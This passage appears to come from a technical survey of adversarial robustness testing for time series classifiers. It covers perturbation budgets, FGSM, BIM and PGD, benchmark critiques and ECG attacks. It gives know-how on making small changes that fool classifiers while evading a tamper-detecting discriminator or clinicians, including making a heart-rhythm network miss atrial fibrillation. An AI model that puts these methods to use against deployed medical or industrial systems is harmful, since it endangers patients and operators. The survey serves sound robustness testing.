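The cutoff corresponds to a period of 8 samples, so only oscillations with shorter periods remain. The experiments used a length ratio of 0.5, which apparently means the segment covers half the series, so it is less local than the word "shapelet" suggests.

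Gu and colleagues tested their attack, SFAttack, on three UCR datasets and three classifiers: InceptionTime, MiniROCKET and a temporal convolutional network. They report that its changes to the series were about 17.4% smaller in L2 norm than those of existing attacks, at a similar success rate. For InceptionTime on the heart data, SFAttack succeeded on 82.6% of series and PGD on 84.1%, but SFAttack's changes were 10% smaller. When they replaced the shapelet with a random segment of the same length, the changes were 15% larger and the success rate hardly differed.

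The perturbation sizes are hard to interpret on their own. Gu and colleagues set an L2 budget of 0.25 but list L2 sizes of 4.6 to 15.3 for SFAttack, which cannot be single changes within that budget. The comparison between attacks may still hold if they measured every attack the same way. They also score invisibility by the amount of low-frequency content, so an attack that deletes low frequencies will score well.

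SGM and SFAttack permit nearly opposite changes. The table applies both criteria to five simple changes in a series of 500 points. SGM penalises the sum of jumps, and the last column gives the share of each change's squared L2 size above SFAttack's cutoff.

| Change | L∞ size | L2 size | Sum of jumps | Share above cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift of 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.24 | 0 | 0% |
| Second half raised by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.1 | Under 1% |
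| Square wave of ±0.1, flipping every 50 points | 0.1 | 2.24 | 1.8 | About 3% |
| Zigzag of ±0.1, flipping at every point | 0.1 | 2.24 | 99.8 | Over 99% |
| Spike of 2.24 at one point | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.48 | About 75% |

SGM strongly penalises the zigzag, while SFAttack's filter leaves it almost intact. Both teams claim that their changes are harder to see, and each could be right for different signals. A zigzag stands out on a smooth spectrum but is hidden in a noisy recording, where a change in level may be easier to notice.

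SFAttack does not cover drift, hum or most disturbances outside the chosen segment. Its high-frequency changes may also be impossible in practice if they enter before a filter that removes fast oscillations. The network may also be more sensitive outside the shapelet. Gu and colleagues show that, for a given L2 size, the best attack confined to a segment raises the loss in proportion to the gradient's L2 size there. A tester looking for the weakest segment should therefore rank segments by the L2 size of the network's gradient in each.

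### Shifts in time

L2 and L∞ distances compare two series point by point, so a small delay can count as a large change. Dynamic time warping discounts such delays, so *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) uses it to define which changes count as small.

For any threshold, the series within that DTW distance of the original include all those within the same squared L2 distance, plus others. Point-by-point matching is one of the alignments DTW allows, so the DTW distance is never larger than the squared L2 distance. The extra series differ from the original mainly in timing, and an attack with an L2 limit excludes them.

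Recomputing DTW at every step of an attack is slow because the work grows with $T^2$. DTW-AR, the attack that Belkhouja and colleagues propose, uses one randomly chosen alignment throughout, so the work per step grows only in proportion to $T$. The distance along this alignment is never less than the DTW distance, so a perturbation that stays within the limit under the fixed alignment also does so under DTW. A new random alignment usually leads to a different adversarial perturbation.

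DTW-AR found a perturbation for every input and every target label that made the network it attacked directly predict that label. It also fooled many networks that were adversarially trained with PGD or FGSM, so robustness to L2 or L∞ changes does not imply robustness to shifts in time.

It is less certain that the warped series are realistic. Belkhouja and colleagues object to L2 limits because they can admit series that belong to another class. In WISDM, a set of movement recordings, some series from different classes were within an L2 distance of 2 of each other, while PGD and FGSM needed a limit of at least 2 for more than 70% of the series. This is a good reason to distrust an L2 limit of 2 on WISDM, but by their theorem, the DTW set with the equivalent limit contains the whole L2 set, including any series from the wrong class. Switching to DTW therefore helps only if the tester also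 chooses a smaller limit.

A small DTW distance does not guarantee similarity either. A spike in an otherwise flat recording can move from the first second to the ninth while the DTW distance from the original stays at zero, which matters if the label depends on when the event happened. Belkhouja and colleagues excluded extreme alignments because they produced series unlike the originals. A tester can limit such shifts more directly by setting a maximum based on how far the recording clock can drift.

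In *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning* (2024), Belkhouja calls finding a good measure of similarity the key challenge and also explores limits on statistical features of a series.

### Changes that a detector misses

If recordings are screened for tampering, that screening can determine which perturbations to test. Sokerin and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to tell altered series from originals. They start with strong attacks, which are easy to detect, then repeatedly cut the attack strength by 20% and retrain the discriminator until its accuracy falls to 90% or below. Their attack then raises the classifier's loss while lowering the discriminator's estimated probability that the series has been altered, with a weight to balance the two aims.

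They report a better trade-off between attack success and concealment than with the alternatives they tried, on six UCR datasets and four kinds of network. The set of allowed perturbations includes any change this discriminator misses, so a different detector might catch the same changes. The set is also not defined in physical units, so it is of little use for specifying sensor noise. It suits a tester who already has a screening tool and wants to know what could get past it.

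### What normalisation and padding rule out

The same change can have very different effects before and after preprocessing. The raw series 1, 2, 3, 4 has mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1.118, so z-normalisation turns it into

$$-1.342,\ -0.447,\ 0.447,\ 1.342.$$

Adding 5 to each value of the series 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 6, 7, 8, 9, and the two series are identical after normalisation. If a pipeline normalises each series separately, a constant offset or a change in gain therefore cannot affect the label unless the sensor reaches the end of its range. Testing for either would produce a perfect score regardless of how sensitive the classifier is to other perturbations.

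Suppose an attack raises the first value of the normalised series by 0.1, to −1.242. The mean becomes 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.967. No raw series could produce this input, because normalisation always gives mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fink and colleagues prove that an L∞ limit on normalised values, however small, allows inputs that no recording could produce.

Normalising the altered series again makes it a possible input but also changes the attack. The series becomes −1.310, −0.488, 0.437, 1.362. Its first value differs from the original by 0.03 instead of 0.1, and the other three values have also changed, so the new series may not fool the network.

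A fault at one raw point can change every value in the normalised input. If the last raw value jumps from 4 to 14, the normalised series becomes −0.763, −0.572, −0.381, 1.716. The spike raises the standard deviation, which squeezes the other three values together. An attack that treats the original mean and standard deviation as fixed leaves out this effect.

Padding causes a similar problem. Some pipelines add zeros to a short series after normalising it, so that every input has the same length. If the pipeline pads the example to six values, the input starts with 0, 0, whatever the sensor recorded. An attack on the network's input can change those zeros, but noise in the sensor cannot.

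Ignoring these constraints can badly distort a test. Under one attack, the CERN network's robust accuracy appeared to be 0.095, but it rose to 0.767 when Fink and colleagues checked the attack's results in the real pipeline. Checking afterwards is not enough, because a search that focuses on impossible inputs may miss possible ones that fool the classifier, making it look safer than it is. It is better to treat normalisation and padding as the first layers of the network, compute gradients through them and alter only the raw recording.

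If a tamperer can write to the data between preprocessing and the network, every input is possible, but someone with that access could probably change the label directly. Pipelines that normalise with a fixed mean and standard deviation from the training set also need separate treatment, because offsets and changes in gain reach the network.

### A specification for a vibration sensor

In a hypothetical example, a sensor on a water pump measures horizontal and vertical acceleration 1,000 times a second. A network classifies each half-second window, 500 samples per channel, as "normal" or "worn bearing". The software normalises each channel of each window separately, then pads it with zeros to 512 samples. All the measurements below are invented.

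The engineer first rests the sensor on an isolated block, where it records only its own electronic noise. The standard deviation is 0.010 m/s² in each channel. She then mounts it on the pump with the pump switched off and the neighbouring machines running. The standard deviations rise to 0.041 m/s² horizontally and 0.022 m/s² vertically. Variances of independent sources add up, so the floor vibration contributes

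$$\sqrt{0.041^2-0.010^2}\approx 0.040 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{0.022^2-0.010^2}\approx 0.020\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

If the floor moves both channels together, their recordings should have a correlation of about 0.87. A much lower measured correlation would mean the channels need more independent noise than she has allowed. Fink and colleagues similarly distinguish shared noise from independent noise.

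She sets a peak limit of 4 standard deviations for each source. If the electronic noise is Gaussian, only about 3% of windows exceed that limit in a given channel. But with a peak limit alone, an attack could hold all 500 points at 4 standard deviations, which ordinary noise never does, so she also limits the root mean square (RMS), which is the L2 size divided by $\sqrt{500}$. For electronic noise, a window's RMS rarely exceeds 1.1 standard deviations. Floor vibration varies more from window to window because it consists of fewer independent waves, so she allows 1.3.

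| Source | Channel | Size | Shape | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor vibration | Both together, horizontal twice as large | Peak 0.16 and 0.08 m/s², RMS 0.052 and 0.026 m/s² | Sum of waves from 2 to 50 Hz | Raw recording |
| Electronic noise | Each separately | Peak 0.04 m/s², RMS 0.011 m/s² | Any | Raw recording |
| Loose cable | One at a time | Up to the sensor's range, ±50 m/s² | Spike of up to 3 samples | Raw recording |
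| Clock error | Both together | 1 sample | Shift earlier or later | Before the software cuts windows |

The floor vibration and the electronic noise are always present, so the attack may combine them. For channel $c$ at time $t$, the change is

$$\delta_{t,c} = a_c\,s_t + e_{t,c},$$

where $s_t$ is the shared wave, $a_c$ is 0.040 or 0.020 m/s², and $e_{t,c}$ is the electronic noise. After each gradient step, the attack shrinks any component that exceeds a limit. It then passes the altered recording through normalisation and padding, which leaves the padded zeros untouched. The engineer tests cable faults and clock errors separately, so that she can tell which source causes a failure. She omits constant offsets and changes in gain because the normalisation removes them.

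These budgets stay the same in physical units when the pump changes speed. The horizontal peak limit for the two combined sources is 0.20 m/s². If a window's standard deviation is 0.8 m/s² at full speed and 0.2 m/s² at idle, that limit equals 0.25 normalised units at full speed and 1.0 at idle. A fixed budget of 0.1 normalised units would allow only 0.08 m/s² at full speed and 0.02 m/s² at idle, although the floor shakes just as much in both cases.

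Before running the attack, the engineer asks a bearing specialist how large the earliest signs of wear are. If they are bursts of 0.5 m/s², the noise budgets are too small to hide or imitate them. If they are only 0.1 m/s², some perturbations within the budgets could erase them, and a missed fault might reflect the limits of the sensor instead of a weakness in the network. She also compares the budgets with new pump-off recordings from another day. If many windows exceed the budgets, her first measurements missed a source of noise, and she needs to identify it before widening them.

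## Measuring how much accuracy small perturbations cost

After defining the perturbation set, the engineer can measure how much the worst change in it lowers accuracy. A series of hundreds of points allows too many changes to try them all, so testers search for the most damaging ones. Most studies of time series classifiers do this with FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM) or PGD.

### FGSM on a four-point series

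FGSM alters a series $X$ as follows:

1. Compute the loss $J$ for a label $\hat{y}$, which can be the correct label or the network's own prediction.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each value in the series.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Add ε wherever the sign is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative.

$$X' = X + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X,\hat{y})\big)$$

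A linear classifier with weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.4) labels a series "normal" if the weighted sum of its values is positive and "faulty" if it is negative. For the series (0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), the weighted sum is 0.10 − 0.03 − 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.09, so the label is "normal". The loss for "normal" rises as the weighted sum falls, so its gradient with respect to the input has the opposite signs to the weights: −, +, −, −.

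| Budget ε | Altered series | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.10, −0.10, 0.10) | 0.09 | Normal |
| 0.05 | (0.15, 0.15, −0.15, 0.05) | 0.02 | Normal |
| 0.1 | (0.10, 0.20, −0.20, 0.00) | −0.05 | Faulty |

The sizes of the four weights add up to 1.4, so the distance formula puts the threshold at ε = 0.09/1.4, or about 0.064.

Moving each of the four values up or down by 0.1 gives 16 possible perturbations. Only two flip the label: the one FGSM produced, and the same one with the third value raised instead of lowered. A random choice would succeed one time in eight, even on a series this short.

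### Why repeated steps find more

In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a full-size step can overshoot. Suppose the margin depends on the change δ at a single point as

$$m(\delta) = 2\,|\delta - 0.05| - 0.03,$$

which a network can build from two ReLUs. At δ = 0 the margin is 0.07, and the gradient shows that raising the value will reduce it. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 raises the value by the full 0.1, where the margin is 0.07 again, and the label stays the same. A change of 0.04 would have flipped it.

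BIM takes steps of a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$X^{(0)} = X, \qquad X^{(i+1)} = \operatorname{clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\Big(X^{(i)} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X^{(i)},\hat{y})\big)\Big).$$

The clip operation moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. With α = 0.02, the margin in the example goes from 0.07 to 0.03 to −0.01, so BIM flips the label on its second step. The number of steps times α must be at least ε, or the search can't reach the edge of the perturbation set. For example, with ε = 0.1, ten steps of 0.005 can move a value only halfway to the limit.

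PGD takes the same kind of step but usually starts from a random point inside the perturbation set. The random start helps when the gradient at the original series is zero, or when following it stops increasing the loss before the prediction changes. Testers often run PGD from several starting points and count a series as flipped if any run changes its predicted class.

After each step, PGD projects the change back into the perturbation set by replacing it with the nearest allowed change. For an L∞ budget, projection is the same as clipping. For an L2 budget, it shrinks the whole change in proportion. For example, the change (0.3, 0.4) has an L2 size of 0.5, so a budget of 0.25 halves it to (0.15, 0.20). A set with several limits, like the engineer's mixture of floor vibration and electronic noise, needs a projection that satisfies all of them at once.

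### The 2019 test on 85 datasets

In 2019, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues provided the first broad evidence on time series. They trained a ResNet on each of the 85 datasets in the 2015 UCR archive and attacked every test series with FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.1, leaving BIM's step size and number of steps at the software's defaults. They report that, on average, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%.

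Those percentages are percentage points, not shares of the original accuracy, as shown by the table that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published with their code. ResNet's accuracy averages 83.2% on the original series, 40.0% under FGSM and 27.3% under BIM, so it falls by 43.2 and 55.9 percentage points, or 52% and 67% of the original accuracy. The unrounded fall for BIM is 55.89 points, so the published 56.89 is probably a misprint.

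| Dataset | Original accuracy | Under FGSM | Under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ham (food spectra) | 80.0% | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| FordA (engine noise) | 91.8% | 33.9% | 21.6% |
| SmallKitchenAppliances (electricity use) | 78.9% | 40.5% | 21.9% |
| wafer (chip manufacturing) | 99.8% | 86.6% | 7.3% |
| OSULeaf (leaf outlines) | 97.9% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| ItalyPowerDemand (electricity demand) | 95.9% | 92.5% | 91.6% |
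| Two_Patterns (simulated) | 100.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Average of all 85 | 83.2% | 40.0% | 27.3% |

FordA has two labels, so random guessing would be right half the time. ResNet did much worse than that under either attack, which means the perturbations steered it to the wrong answer rather than just blurring the signal. BIM pushed accuracy below 20% on more than half of the 85 datasets. Han's later PGD attack on InceptionTime reduced accuracy less on average, but he used different settings.

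A one-step test such as FGSM can be very misleading. On the wafer dataset, testing with FGSM alone would give an accuracy of 86.6%, although changes within the same budget reduce it to 7.3%. As ε increased on FordA, FGSM began to fail, while BIM brought accuracy almost to zero. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the network cannot have become safer.

### Which datasets resisted

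Ismail Fawaz and colleagues noticed that three simulated datasets, CBF, Two_Patterns and synthetic_control, were among the six hardest to attack. They suggest that people designed these classes to be easy to tell apart, so small changes are not enough to make a classifier confuse them. But these are only half of the archive's simulated datasets, and BIM cut accuracy on another, ShapeletSim, from 100% to 36.1%.

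They also found that classifiers were harder to fool on short series. ItalyPowerDemand has the shortest series in the archive, with 24 points each, and the predicted class for the example they plot changed only at ε = 0.3 or more. They reason that an attacker can add less total perturbation to a short series. Yet accuracy on ProximalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup, a set of bone outlines with only 80 points each, fell from 83.9% to 8.3% under BIM. A classifier can still have a small margin relative to its gradient on a short series, so testing its robustness is more reliable than inferring it from length.

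### When an attack corrects a mistake

On one dataset, DiatomSizeReduction, the attacks raised ResNet's accuracy, from 30.1% to 46.7% under FGSM. The researchers didn't use the test labels to compute the attacks, so they must have computed the loss from the network's own predictions. Such an attack pushes each series away from the label the network gave it, which can correct the prediction if that label was wrong.

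This affects other results too. Ham has two labels, so if BIM had flipped every prediction, the 20% that were wrong would have become right, and accuracy would have fallen from 80% to exactly 20%, the figure in the table. The accuracies before and after BIM also add up to 100% on Wine, BeetleFly, Strawberry and yoga, which have two labels as well. BIM most likely flipped nearly every prediction on these datasets, even though the accuracies under BIM range from 3.8% to 38.9%.

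Robust accuracy should not include series that the classifier mislabelled before the attack and labelled correctly after it. ResNet originally mislabelled 16.8% of the series on average, so these corrections can account for at most 16.8 points of its 27.3% average accuracy under BIM. Its average robust accuracy was therefore between 10.5% and 27.3%. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by attacking only the series that the classifier gets right.

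### Transfer to another network

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues then tested an FCN on the series they had altered to fool ResNet. Its average accuracy fell from 81.4% to 43.2% on the FGSM series and to 38.5% on the BIM series. They report these falls as 38.2% and 42.8%, again meaning percentage points. An attacker who can't see a network's weights can therefore still greatly reduce its accuracy, using series altered to fool a similar network of their own.

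BIM's advantage over FGSM shrank from 12.7 points on ResNet to 4.6 when the perturbed series were transferred to the FCN, so much of the extra harm from repeated steps depends on details of the particular network. On the wafer dataset, the BIM series reduced ResNet's accuracy to 7.3% but left the FCN's at 81.2%, while the FGSM series reduced the FCN's to 64.3%.

These conditions favoured transfer because both networks learned from the same training series, use filters of length 8, 5 and 3, and average over time at the end. An attacker who lacks the training data or faces a very different design may do much worse. A transfer test can show that keeping the weights secret gives little protection, but a classifier that withstands transferred perturbations may still fail under a direct attack.

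### Whether older methods hold up better

Fazle Karim, Somshubra Majumdar and Houshang Darabi attacked an FCN and a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*. The DTW classifier has no gradient to follow, so they worked through a substitute:

1. They recorded the classifier's predictions on half of the archive's test series.
2. They trained a small network, the student, to reproduce those predictions.
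3. They trained another network to alter each series so that the student gave a chosen wrong label, with a penalty on the size of the change.
4. They gave the altered series to the original classifier and counted those it had labelled correctly before and now labelled differently.

"Adversarial Attacks on Time Series" reports successful attacks on both a fully convolutional network (FCN) and a nearest-neighbor classifier using dynamic time warping (DTW) on all 42 datasets, and concludes that the FCN is more vulnerable. The FCN did worst by a wide margin when attacked through its own gradients. But the DTW classifier could be attacked only through a student network trained to imitate it, so the difference partly reflects how much access the attack had to each classifier.

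The fairer comparison attacks both the FCN and the DTW classifier through a student model. A statistical test shows a clear difference (p ≈ 0.0007), but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. One passage reports more successful attacks on the FCN than on the DTW classifier, and another reports that the FCN had the fewest of all. On the Trace dataset, with one target label, attacks through a student fooled the FCN on one series and the DTW classifier on nine, while attacks through the FCN's own gradients fooled it on 37. With another target label, most of the attacks on Trace found no adversarial examples.

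Karim and colleagues also penalised large changes without setting a fixed limit on their size, so one classifier's inputs may have been changed more than the other's. They counted flips among correctly labelled series but didn't divide by the number of such series, which makes a more accurate classifier look more fragile. Their results show that a nearest-neighbour classifier is vulnerable, but not whether it is more or less vulnerable than a network.

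Noise in the training data is a separate problem. According to *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023), nearest-neighbour classification with DTW is highly sensitive to it. This is because a single bad training series determines the label of every new series that falls closest to it.

Few published attacks target the strongest older methods. Gu and colleagues included MiniROCKET in their tests on three datasets, but there is too little evidence on ROCKET or HIVE-COTE to say whether they withstand small changes better than a deep network.

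ROCKET's design doesn't make it safe in any obvious way. Its accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of positive values in each filter's output, according to *MINIROCKET* (2020). Consider again the filter (−1, 0, 1) on the series 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, now with an offset of 0.05. The output is

$$0.05,\ 0.05,\ 3.05,\ 3.05,\ 0.05,\ -2.95,\ -2.95,\ 0.05,$$

and six of the eight values are positive. Adding the change (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1, 0.1, 0) pushes all four of the small outputs below zero, so the proportion drops from 6/8 to 2/8. The maximum, which is ROCKET's other feature, only moves from 3.05 to 3.25.

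An example with one filter shows little about a classifier with 10,000, because a single perturbation has to shift many features in a harmful direction at once. But it does show why a gradient attack could make the classifier look more robust than it is. The proportion of positive outputs stays constant until some output crosses zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM no useful direction. A tester needs either a smooth approximation of the proportion or a method that works without gradients.

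### Tests that see only the outputs

A tester can estimate a gradient from the classifier's scores alone by changing one value at a time slightly and observing the effect. In the four-point example, raising the first value by 0.01 raises the score from 0.090 to 0.095. Dividing 0.005 by 0.01 gives 0.5, which is the first weight. A series of 500 points needs 501 queries for each step of the attack. Changing all the points at random in each query takes fewer queries but mixes their effects.

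Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, reduce the number of queries by first searching for influential points. Their method, BlackTreeS, perturbs large regions of the series, keeps those that affect the score most, and repeats the process on smaller pieces of them until it reaches single points. It then estimates the gradient only at those points. On UWave, a set of three-channel recordings, choosing points at random instead lowered the attack's average success rate from 57.5% to 27.5%.

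Five networks were tested on 88 UWave series, with ε = 0.3. An attack counted as successful only if it made the network give a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error.

| Attack | Information it uses | Success on one convolutional network | Average over five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradients | 43.2% | 25.9% |
| PGD | Gradients | 58.0% | 41.6% |
| Substitute network | Outputs, to train an imitation | 33.0% | 10.9% |
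| SPSA | Scores | 98.9% | 45.0% |
| AutoZOOM | Scores | 100.0% | 52.3% |
| BlackTreeS | Scores | 100.0% | 57.5% |

Against the convolutional network, the gradient attack PGD succeeded only 58% of the time, while three score-based attacks succeeded almost every time. This is strange because anyone who has a network's gradients can also read its scores, so a well-run gradient attack should do at least as well as one that uses scores alone. The gap suggests that PGD's settings were poor, and its result greatly understated how fragile the network was.

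The substitute network did badly here, averaging 10.9%, even though altered series transferred well in the 2019 study. That study counted any change of label and used two similar networks trained on the same data. Ding and colleagues required a change to a chosen label and attacked recurrent and self-attention networks as well as convolutional ones.

Output-only tests are useful when a supplier provides a classifier without its weights, or when the classifier has no usable gradient, as with HIVE-COTE. They also provide a check on gradient tests, as the UWave results show.

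### Learned generators

A generator is a network that someone trains in advance to produce harmful changes, so that attacking a new series takes one pass instead of a fresh search. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, describe a generator $G$ whose output is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\tanh(G(X)).$$

The values of tanh lie between −1 and 1, so no value in the series changes by more than ε. Training adjusts $G$ until the changes make a fixed classifier choose the wrong label. The main version needs the classifier's gradients during training but not afterwards. Another version trains $G$ to reproduce changes already computed with BIM.

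They compared attacks on nine combinations of three network types and three UCR datasets with two labels each. BIM, which they call iFGSM, changed the most labels in six combinations, and one of their generators did in the other three. The comparison favours the generators somewhat, because they reported the best result among several generator designs. The budgets were also large, from 0.3 to 0.4.

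A generator's main advantage is speed, which matters if a tester has millions of series to attack. It can also find failures that a gradient search misses. On PowerCons, a set of electricity readings, BIM changed 11.3% of a recurrent network's labels and FGSM changed 36.1%, but a generator applied in repeated steps changed 67.4%, so the network would have looked robust to a tester who ran only BIM.

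The generators that imitate BIM provide a similar check. Baronov and colleagues argue that a perfect imitation of BIM cannot fool a network more often than BIM itself does. On two networks trained on the Strawberry dataset, an imperfect imitation fooled the network more often than BIM did, so BIM had missed some harmful changes.

### Pretrained models

Much of the work on pretrained time series models concerns forecasting rather than classification. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting models and found that small changes to the input could reverse a predicted trend or shift its level. A forecast has no decision boundary to cross, so these results don't show how often such changes would make a classifier built on an encoder such as MOMENT assign the wrong label.

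*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification* (Kroll, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tests three encoders, all trained without labels, on 128 UCR datasets with ε = 0.1. The most robust was TS2Vec, whose accuracy fell by at most 8% under five kinds of attack. But Li and colleagues' SWAP attack succeeded against the same encoder 65.1% of the time. The two studies use different measures and settings, but the gap is wide enough to give reason to doubt the milder result until someone runs all the attacks under the same limits.

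### Reading and reporting a result

Suppose a test set has 300 series. The classifier labels 282 of them correctly, and the attack flips 90 of those 282.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 282/300 | 0.94 |
| Robust accuracy | (282 − 90)/300 | 0.64 |
| Absolute fall | 0.94 − 0.64 | 30 percentage points |
| Flip rate | 90/282 | 31.9% |

The flip rate is also the relative fall in accuracy, 0.30/0.94. If a report states only that "accuracy fell by 30%", readers can't tell whether the fall is absolute or relative. Kroll lists both, and notes that results are hard to compare because studies also use different budgets and norms.

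Neither robust accuracy nor the flip rate is enough alone. A second classifier might label 240 of the 300 series correctly before the attack and get 48 of those wrong after it. Its robust accuracy is also 0.64, but its flip rate is only 20%. The first classifier is better for a user who expects no tampering and little noise, because it labels more of the original series correctly. The second looks less fragile mainly because it labeled fewer series correctly before the attack.

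The denominator also matters. Some studies count every changed prediction, including those that were wrong before the attack. If the attack also changes 12 of the 18 series that the first classifier had mislabelled, the share of changed predictions is 102/300, or 34%. If 10 of those 12 become correct, plain accuracy on the altered series is 202/300, or 0.67, while robust accuracy is 0.64.

With 300 test series, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points either way at the 95% level, so accuracies of 0.64 and 0.67 are not meaningfully different. The attack search can also miss harmful perturbations, which this range doesn't account for, so robust accuracy is an upper estimate. Fink and colleagues label their own figures as optimistic for this reason.

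Combining several attacks tightens the estimate, as long as the tester counts a series as flipped when any of the attacks flips it. Suppose a second attack flips 80 of the 282 correct series, including 25 that survived the first attack. Together the two attacks flip 115, so robust accuracy is at most 167/300, or 0.56. The more damaging attack alone would give 0.64, and averaging the two would give an even higher figure.

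A reader needs the following details to judge or repeat a test:

- the perturbation set and budget, in physical units and in the classifier's input units
- whether the changes went through the real preprocessing
- the attack, its step size, the number of steps and the number of starting points
- whether the loss used the correct labels or the network's predictions
- clean accuracy, robust accuracy, the flip rate and the number of test series

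A curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget is more useful than the accuracy at a single budget, because readers with different sensors may need results for different budgets. The tester can plot this curve by recording the smallest budget that changes the predicted class of each series. For the four-point series, that budget would be 0.064.

### Signs of a weak test

Several patterns in the results indicate that the search was too weak, whatever the classifier's real robustness.

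| Sign | Why it points to a weak search | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps do less harm than one | Repeated steps can correct an overshoot, so they should find at least as much | PowerCons, recurrent network: BIM 11.3%, FGSM 36.1% |
| An output-only attack beats a gradient attack | A tester with gradients also has the outputs | UWave, convolutional network: BlackTreeS 100%, PGD 58% |
| Robust accuracy rises with the budget | The larger set contains every change in the smaller one | FordA under FGSM |
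| More steps or starting points keep lowering robust accuracy | The search had not finished | Run PGD with twice as many steps |
| Some series survive an enormous budget | The attack could turn any series into one from another class | Raise ε to several standard deviations |
| Random changes do about as much harm | The search is getting little from the gradient | Add random changes of the same size as a control |

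The random control takes very little compute. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, random changes succeeded on 1.4% of the series in the LowVar dataset and PGD succeeded on 84.6%, but the two tests used different explanation methods. If random changes and PGD succeed at similar rates, the tester should first check whether the gradient is zero for many series. This can happen with a feature like ROCKET's proportion of positive values, or with a network so confident that its loss rounds to zero. In the second case, attacking the margin instead of the loss usually restores a useful gradient.

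## Testing classifiers on heart traces and accelerator signals

Most of the attacks described so far changed labels in archive datasets, where nobody acts on the classifier's output. Doctors act on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and operators at CERN act on beam-loss signals. Researchers have also tested classifiers for these signals more realistically than most. Cardiologists examined altered ECGs, and the CERN team ran its attacks through the preprocessing that the operators use.

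### An attack on heart traces

The best-known test on ECGs is *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2020), published in *Nature Medicine*. The team's preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019), describes the methods in full.

The data came from the 2017 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, a public competition that supplied 8,528 single-channel recordings, each between 9 seconds and about a minute long. Each recording had one of four labels: normal rhythm (5,076 recordings), atrial fibrillation (758), another rhythm (2,415) or noise (279). In atrial fibrillation (AF), the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating regularly. Han and colleagues trained a 13-layer convolutional network, a design that had won the competition, on 90% of the recordings and tested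 it on the rest. Its average accuracy on the three rhythm labels was 0.88, compared with about 0.6 for always answering "normal".

Ordinary PGD left square waves on the traces, which no heart produces, so the team restricted the search to smooth changes. The search adjusts a list of values θ, as long as the trace, and adds a blurred copy of it:

$$x' = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \theta * K_i.$$

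Here $*$ is convolution, and each $K_i$ is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped filter whose weights add up to 1. The five kernels are 5 to 19 points long. The blur leaves a constant shift of 10 in θ unchanged but shrinks a zigzag between +10 and −10 to about ±0.4. The search computes its gradients through the blur, so it looks for changes that still work after smoothing.

No value in θ could exceed 10 in magnitude, so no point on the trace could move by more than 10. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) gives this limit as 10 microvolts (µV), about 1% of the main spike in a typical heartbeat.

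For recordings that showed atrial fibrillation (AF), the attack had to make the network label them normal, because a missed case can lead to stroke or heart failure. For the other recordings, any wrong label counted as a success. The attack succeeded on 74% of the test recordings that the network had labelled correctly. If the accuracy of 0.88 holds for the whole test set, robust accuracy was about 0.23.

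That 74% doesn't measure how often the attack could hide AF. A tenth of the data would contain only about 76 AF recordings out of 853, so the figure mostly reflects recordings with other labels. The Medical Xpress news report *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) wrongly describes the 74% as the share of normal traces that the network mistook for AF.

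### What the clinicians noticed

Two specialists, one of them a cardiac electrophysiologist, compared 250 altered traces with their originals. On average, they judged that both traces belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the pairs. The network had classified altered traces differently from their originals even when specialists saw the same condition in both.

Deciding whether two traces match is easier than diagnosing one alone. *ECGadv* (2019), a separate ECG attack study, describes a stricter test in which cardiologists labelled 48 traces in random order (12 originals and three altered versions of each). They gave every altered trace the same label as its original. The sample of 12 originals is small, but the two studies agree.

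Han and colleagues also asked their two specialists to tell altered traces from real ones in 100 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the specialists were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% for the smooth attack. The better specialist scored 65% on the smooth traces, which someone guessing would match or beat only about once in 500 tries. The smooth changes were therefore hard to spot but not quite "indistinguishable", the word used in the preprint.

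The researchers suggest that people aren't misled by these changes because they rely on coarse features, such as the interval between heartbeats and the shape of the small P wave before each beat. A change of 10 µV hardly moves the spikes, so the intervals stay the same. A simple program that measures only those intervals could therefore provide an independent check for AF, since irregular intervals are one of its main signs.

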